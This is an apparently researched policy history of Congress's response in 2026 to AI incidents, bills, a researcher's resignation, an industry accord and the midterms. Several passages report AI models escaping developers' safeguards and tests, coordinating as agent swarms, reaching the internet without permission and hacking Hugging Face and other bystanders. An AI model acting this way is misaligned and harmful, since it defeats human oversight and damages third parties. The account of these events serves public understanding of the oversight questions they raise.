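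The bill's kill switch would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew its models were involved. The bill's provisions on incident reports and records fit the July events better. The kill switch fits the June episode, when the government had no suitable law for dealing with Anthropic's models. Lieu made this argument in August, writing that officials had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

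Six House members introduced the second bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. Its main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had developed it from their draft Great American AI Act. Like the draft, it combined transparency rules, incident reports and independent audits for large developers with a national standard in place of state rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect.

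Neither bill could have been written from scratch in two days. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft in June, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time, and Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting that month. On 21 July, before OpenAI's announcement the same day, Warner proposed government testing of the most powerful models. The incident opened a policy window for people who had proposals ready. Five of the eight members who introduced the two House bills had signed the letter of 13 May, so the spring's news may have prepared the sponsors, though it had not yet led to a law.

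The bills did not get through committee despite the attention. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

### The employees' letter and Congress's questions

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison 2026). Signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

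They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow that development later, and argued that no company or country could do so alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a pause.

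Legislators could hardly dismiss the signers as ignorant of the technology. But the signers were not revealing anything their employers wanted hidden. OpenAI welcomed the letter and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The request was also broad, and a member of Congress who fully agreed with it would have had no bill to cosponsor. The Kill Switch Act, introduced five days earlier, dealt with emergencies at individual companies rather than the pace of the whole field.

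Others wanted facts first. On 31 July dozens of public interest groups urged Congress to investigate. The same day, the leaders of the Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, Ogles and Illinois Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked Sam Altman for a briefing on how the models had got past OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)).

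Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, publicly demanded answers in three letters on 10 August. In the first, signed by 19 Democrats, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings at which AI company heads would testify under oath. The other two went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had left tests and hacked other organisations on three occasions. The letters to the companies contained 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Doris Matsui, another signer of the May letter, led the effort with Casar, and 29 lawmakers joined the letter to OpenAI (Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026)).

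Members of the minority party cannot compel anyone to answer their questions. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. Casar called both companies' replies insufficient because neither had released its logs. He said OpenAI had left questions open, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. So six weeks after the announcement, a member of Congress who had asked directly still could not establish when the government first heard from OpenAI.

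At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined the incident and published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. Casar cited it and OpenAI's own report to point out that about 1,200 agents had coordinated with each other and some 700 had taken part in the attack, which was far larger than the first announcement suggested. He also objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only a limited period. Fortune gives this period as 7 to 13 July and Casar as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the first escape in May.

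### Asking constituents to write

PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, also responded quickly, publishing *Write to your representative* in the week of OpenAI's announcement. The page explained the incident in a few paragraphs and helped readers find their legislator. It recommended a "short, personal email" and said this would take five minutes. That is good advice, because staff heavily discount identical messages. PauseAI overstated the case when it told readers that the public would never have known about the incident without OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, though without OpenAI's disclosure people might never have learned whose models were responsible.

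5 Calls, a website that gives Americans phone scripts for contacting Congress, published *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* with text from ControlAI. In the script, the caller gives a name, city and postcode, asks the member to cosponsor H.R. 9917, and offers a one-sentence reason about AI outpacing human understanding. 5 Calls asks callers who reach voicemail to leave their street address so that the office counts their call.

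The script leaves a blank for the name of a representative or senator, but a senator can't cosponsor a House bill. It also omits the Hugging Face attack, which was the most memorable reason to call. The page lists mandatory testing before release as part of the bill, but Lieu's summary of the bill doesn't include it.

Some people also argued for writing in the week of the employees' letter. A legislator would then hear much the same message from AI experts, voters and the news, and the three together might persuade where one would not. This is plausible but untested. The Kill Switch Act was five days old by then, so writers could have named it. But some people who argued for writing that week said exact wording hardly mattered, because they thought no particular bill was at stake and staff would tally every such email as support for regulating AI.

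The number of people who wrote or called is unknown. Neither PauseAI nor 5 Calls gives a total on its page, and no congressional office appears to have published one. By early June, ControlAI was already reporting its figure of more than 195,000 messages, so that number does not measure the response in July.

The two House bills came only two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the 5 Calls script could not exist until one of them had a number, so letters prompted by the incident did not produce the bills. The sponsors' announcements do not mention mail from constituents. Lieu and Moran cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office).

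Messages may still have helped recruit cosponsors. 5 Calls could help test this by publishing how many people in each district used its script, so that anyone could compare the counts with the dates members joined the bill.

### Briefings compared with the incident

The company briefings gave a few members and staffers useful technical information three months before the public had proof that the danger was real. They could watch a model find flaws and could question its makers. But Casar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had taken months to detect its three incidents. Some of those incidents may already have happened when its executives met with the committee in May, and the executives could have honestly left them out because they did not yet know about them.

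Members also discussed different remedies depending on how they had learned of the risk. Those who watched Mythos find flaws talked mostly about getting the model to defenders and staying ahead of China. After the July attack, members talked about audits, shutdowns and what companies do inside their own laboratories. Both groups were reacting to the same hacking ability, which a company presented in May as something the country could use and which was used against a bystander in July without anyone's permission.

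The government demonstration of jailbroken models was more independent than the company briefings and reached more members, but it covered a different danger. Only the July incident showed all of Congress that a leading developer could lose control of its models. It also gave members evidence from outside the developer, because the victim had investigated the attack with its own tools.

However, public incidents are an unreliable way to inform a legislature. This one did limited damage, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Congress might instead have first heard of the problem through an attack on a hospital or a water plant. It is also unclear how long OpenAI would have taken to find out if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder.

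After the incident, the administration went back to dealing with the companies in private. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the administration invited several of them to review its draft framework for testing models before release, and planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. As of 9 September, the framework still had no public rules for reporting incidents, and Congress had not decided what counts as an incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

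## An insider's warning and the response in Washington, September to December 2026

By early September 2026 most members of Congress had moved on from the July incident. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May, that company officials had known for weeks, and that OpenAI had just released a model that was much harder to monitor than earlier ones. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

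Four days later a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Congress passed none of their proposals before the midterm elections on 3 November. The main result of the autumn was voluntary promises that companies made to the president.

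### Coxon's post and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), members of Congress noticed his line that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He suggested that a pause in AI development could be a solution but did not name a bill.

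Several people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

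On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The software blogger paddo was unimpressed, and in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) described the essay as a plan to keep building.

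The thread had 104 million views within a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), and 169 million by 13 September. paddo calculates that the later total was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which implies about 6 million for Leike. X counts views from anywhere in the world and can count one person several times, so the totals greatly overstate how many American voters read the thread. The comparison is still striking because Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, was more senior than Coxon and had worked more directly on the problem.

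### Why members listened this time

Coxon added little to what Congress could already have known. His central claim was about what AI developers believe, and many of them had already made their worries public in the 2023 statement on extinction and the employees' letter of July. Their beliefs are also only indirect evidence of the danger, because Coxon's colleagues could confirm that they were frightened and still be wrong.

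One difference between Coxon's warning and the July letter was that his was personal and blunt, and he gave up money to make it. He wrote about people dying, while the letter made a technical request and its signers kept their jobs. A member of Congress with no technical training can understand a financial sacrifice more easily than a safety test.

The other employees' replies probably mattered just as much. A company can usually portray a former employee who attacks it as mistaken or bitter. Here the head of the relevant research team publicly agreed while still working there, and the chief executive mostly agreed four days later.

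The July incident had also given members of Congress an example to cite. In 2024, Ted Lieu had said that being scared of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate, and that he needed to know what harm Congress would be trying to stop. By September 2026, he was promoting his own kill switch bill. In the week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, but the evidence they cited was the hacking. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer networks (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

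The election was eight weeks away when Coxon resigned, so members also needed something to tell voters. The incident and the resignation seem to have worked together, though nobody can separate their effects from each other or from the election's. A few members who already followed AI had introduced bills in July, but in September members who had rarely discussed it also wanted to be seen responding.

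The strongest evidence that Coxon himself made a difference is a Semafor report of 10 September, cited by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. People familiar with the talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune told Semafor that his resignation had largely motivated the senators' bill on catastrophic risks. These sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to look urgent. But Cruz had led the effort to ban state AI laws in 2025, so his involvement is more surprising than a long-standing supporter of regulation's would be.

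### Years of groundwork in Congress

Campaigners had been preparing congressional offices for such a moment since 2023, when Akash Wasil met with staffers. The work was often discouraging. In 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that the Center for AI Policy, whose mission was to "directly convince Congress" to pass strong safety laws, would have to shut down unless it found new money within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

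The industry had far more money. Technology companies with large AI businesses spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. The newsletter also quotes IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, as saying his side had "simply outmaneuvered" the safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington.

Some safety groups turned to the public instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced social media creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. Fellows had to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or the risk of catastrophe. Safety groups also worked with established stars such as the YouTuber Hank Green. Some people who saw Coxon's posts may therefore have heard the argument before.

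Others focused on Republicans. Humans First, a group aimed at Trump's supporters, got more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to sign a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that people from effective altruism had a role in the group's origins. That movement uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Some of Trump's allies suspected Humans First of being "astroturf", a wealthy interest disguised as a grassroots campaign. On 15 September Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders were due to speak at a Washington gathering in favour of AI guardrails, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*.

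The effect of this preparation is hard to judge. All of it was in place on 4 September, when Congress was paying little attention, so it was not enough by itself. But it probably helps explain why members responded with bills as well as statements. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned.

### Four days before the recess

Both chambers were away when Coxon posted. The House was due back on Monday 14 September for four days and would then leave until 9 November, six days after the election.

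Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session the day after the post. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to bring the House back immediately and keep it in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Lieu, Lori Trahan and George Whitesides, also Democrats, had signed it by Friday afternoon (Solender (2026), in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*).

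Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress raced into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred that members meet with the heads of AI companies, an idea he had raised with President Trump. Trump wrote the next day that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Johnson had a reasonable point about haste. Members had four days, and they had not agreed on what problem to solve. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But Congress can act fairly quickly after a shock if its leaders want to. It passed a gun safety law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Johnson could also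 have started hearings without promising a law.

The table lists the main proposals and what stood in their way.

| Proposal | Backers | Main obstacle in September |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the House recess | Liccardo and three other Democrats; Luna wanted a special session | Johnson controlled the calendar and opposed emergency action |
| A kill switch that companies control | Senator John Kennedy | He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block |
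| A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Hawley and Blumenthal | Leaders had to schedule a vote, and the bill would usually need 60 |
| A duty on developers to prevent catastrophe | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | No public text; disputes over how far to go |
| A ban on superintelligence and a new federal AI agency | Sanders and Casar | Divided Democrats; introduced after the House was due to leave |
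| A select committee on AI | Senator Ruben Gallego; Lieu in private | Had to wait for the next Congress |

Kennedy had raised the possibility of extinction at the May 2023 hearing. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. He thought his own bill was the only one that could pass soon, but was unsure whether anyone would object. It differs from Lieu's mainly in letting companies, not the government, decide when to use the switch.

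The companies' public agreement did not lead to a common position on legislation either. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the resulting bill would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). On 25 September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) still reported little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month.

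### Sanders's briefing and bill

The day after Coxon's post, Sanders invited all senators to a one-hour private briefing on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Sanders told his colleagues that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about the dangers AI poses for humanity, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026).

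Cotra was probably the most useful speaker, because she was one of the few people outside OpenAI who had examined the records of the attack. Senators could have read Hinton's and Tegmark's opinions elsewhere. An hour was short for three speakers and questions, and all three speakers were already worried about advanced AI. A sceptical senator would have learned more from watching one of them answer an equally qualified critic. Nobody appears to have published a list of the senators who attended, so it is unclear whether the briefing reached anyone who was not already interested.

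Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked the administration for a different briefing, a classified one for all senators on tests of frontier AI, Chinese access to advanced chips and cyberattacks on American infrastructure. These topics resembled those members had heard about in the spring. Sanders wanted senators to discuss whether people could lose control of AI altogether.

On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill had no realistic chance of passing in that Congress, but it gave people who shared Coxon's view something specific to ask for, which the employees' letter in July had not done. Other Democrats preferred narrower steps, such as tougher safety reviews or mandatory reports on catastrophic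 risks.

### How much members heard from constituents

There is little direct evidence that constituents prompted the September response. The members Solender quoted on 11 September talked about Coxon, his colleagues and the need for Congress to act, not about calls or letters. Luna and Sanders responded within a day of the post, while most offices compile mail reports weekly. Calls could have alerted some offices sooner, but Luna and Sanders were more likely reacting to the same posts as everyone else.

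If one view in 10,000 had led to a message to Congress, 169 million views would have produced about 17,000 messages, or about 32 for each member. That is about 1% of a normal week's mail, too little to put AI among an office's top issues, though perhaps enough for a staffer to mention it to the member. The true rate is unknown, and no office seems to have published a count of the messages it received.

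People did show concern in other ways. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) includes a photograph of an AI protest in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that month. But AI protests are often about data centres or jobs, so a member of Congress who sees one cannot assume that the crowd is worried about extinction.

The recess made House members easier to reach, although it also stopped them from voting. From mid-September until the election they were campaigning at home, where constituents could question them at public meetings without going through a scheduler or an intern. Constituents could also ask both candidates for a promise about the next Congress. This was probably more useful than writing to ask for a vote that Johnson would not allow.

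### The sceptics in Congress and the press

Some senior Democrats doubted Coxon. One ranking member (the most senior minority-party member of a committee) told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

That rule is sensible for someone who meets advocates every day, because many of them exaggerate. But it cannot distinguish a false alarm from a correct warning about something extreme, and officials in 1939 could have used it to dismiss the atomic bomb. The same member supported a select committee on AI because it "would be a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject in depth. The member was therefore judging the warning largely by how it sounded. The member's judgment matters more since the election, because ranking members usually become committee chairs when their party wins control.

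Other critics thought the warning drew attention away from harms already happening. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

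What the House did that week does not fit the worry that extinction risk distracts Congress from present harms, though the worry is fair because attention in Congress is scarce. The only AI-related bill Johnson planned to bring to a vote addressed a present harm rather than extinction, and was meant to stop data centres from raising people's energy bills. Some measures would also serve both causes, since investigators could use a company's incident reports whether the victim was one hospital or a whole country.

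Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic might welcome a slowdown for financial reasons, because their companies were spending money very fast. They also argued that the government could use existing laws instead of panicking. Trump was also suspicious of the companies, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

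A financial motive could help explain why three rival executives agreed within hours, but it is a much less convincing explanation for Coxon, who gave up shares. Nor would a financial motive show whether the danger is real, because a company may have a selfish reason to say something true. The possibility of such a motive is a good reason for Congress to get its evidence from someone other than the companies.

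This is harder than it sounds because some advocates have ties to the companies too. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were funding organisations that warn about AI's harms. Members should know about such funding, just as they should know who pays an industry lobbyist, but it does not make the warnings false.

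### The White House Accord of 29 September

On 29 September, 15 days after Trump called the danger a hoax, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The name is misleading. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. A constituent who writes to Congress about "superintelligence" may now have to say which meaning they intend.

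The accord's commitments are voluntary. The White House set deadlines for them on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

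The auditors matter more than the safety teams, because several of the companies already had such teams. An outsider with access to a company's records might have noticed the first warnings before the July attack. But companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to check against. The companies will also pay the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but laws punish them for hiding problems, and the voluntary accord has no such penalties.

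It is unclear how much Coxon influenced the accord. It came three weeks after he resigned, and it closely resembles Johnson's idea of sitting down with the companies, which had just said they wanted to slow down. Trump may have signed it because he had become worried, or because it weakened the case for a law. Either way, he did not need a vote in Congress, so constituents had no chance to ask their members to strengthen it.

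### Money and votes in the midterms

Companies and investors had prepared for the elections long before Coxon resigned. Their largest campaign group was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the network's main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm a16z, with $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, with $25 million together. The network wants one federal law that overrides state AI laws.

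Most of Leading the Future's $140 million was unspent before the election, and *The Influence Machine* described this money as a standing threat to any candidate who became inconvenient. It put the safety side's total disclosed spending at about $5.5 million, but noted that the main safety group, Public First Action, does not have to reveal all its donors. Anthropic had announced a $20 million gift to that group in February, so companies were funding both sides of the campaign.

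The balance had reversed by election day. Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, $27.9 million by the industry's side and $44.4 million by its opponents. The industry's spending equaled only about a fifth of what Leading the Future had available. The industry's reason for holding back is unknown. It may have decided that attacking supporters of AI safety would backfire that autumn, or it may be saving the money.

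Two of the groups that opposed the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. Some may have lost anyway, because groups often target candidates who are already likely to lose, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Without polling from before the advertisements ran, nobody can say how many of the losses the groups caused.

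Voters were clearest about data centres, going against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question did not separate people worried about electricity bills from people worried about extinction, but the ballot measures suggest that the first group was large. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

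Candidates could nevertheless conclude from these results that opposing the AI industry was safe. Before the election, many had reason to fear Leading the Future's money. That conclusion may influence how members vote in 2027 more than anything they heard in a briefing, even if few of the voters behind these results were thinking about AI strategic risk.

### Plans for the Congress of January 2027

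Democrats won both chambers. In September, many of them had already described AI as work for the next Congress, and Joe Morelle of New York said it should be one of the top priorities. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

The power to issue subpoenas may be the most important change for informing members. When Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic for records in August, he was in the minority and could not make them answer. A committee chair in the majority can usually demand documents and testimony. Congress could then find out when OpenAI first told the government about the July attack without relying on the company's goodwill.

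In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not yet decided on the plan for a select committee, and some members feared that it would intrude on their own committees' subjects. But most of the people who spoke to Solender thought the plan had wide support and the committee had a decent chance of being created. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which several committees now handle separately. A select committee would have staff who worked only on AI, unlike the staffers Wasil met in 2023. But select committees usually investigate and recommend, and cannot send a bill to the floor, so the ordinary committees, including any led by the sceptical ranking member, would still have to approve a law.

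Oz Amram, who runs a website that tracks what members of Congress have said about extinction from AI, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram (2026) discloses in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* that Anthropic's model Claude graded all the statements first, and that he then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House. If the count is about right, it covers 42% of the Senate and 28% of the House. Even if all 42 senators backed the same bill, it would need 18 more votes to reach 60, and making a public statement falls far short of making the issue a priority.

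The choice of Senate majority leader may also matter, because the leader largely decides which bills get a vote. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for the position. Amram gives Van Hollen the top grade for his statements on AI risk and Schumer the second-highest.

Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, also called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). It hoped that Democrats would pay more attention to consumer protection and access to the technology's benefits. Members will therefore hear requests for "safety standards" from both the industry and its critics. They will have to ask each side which tests a model must pass and who can stop its release, and Trump can veto any bill they agree on.
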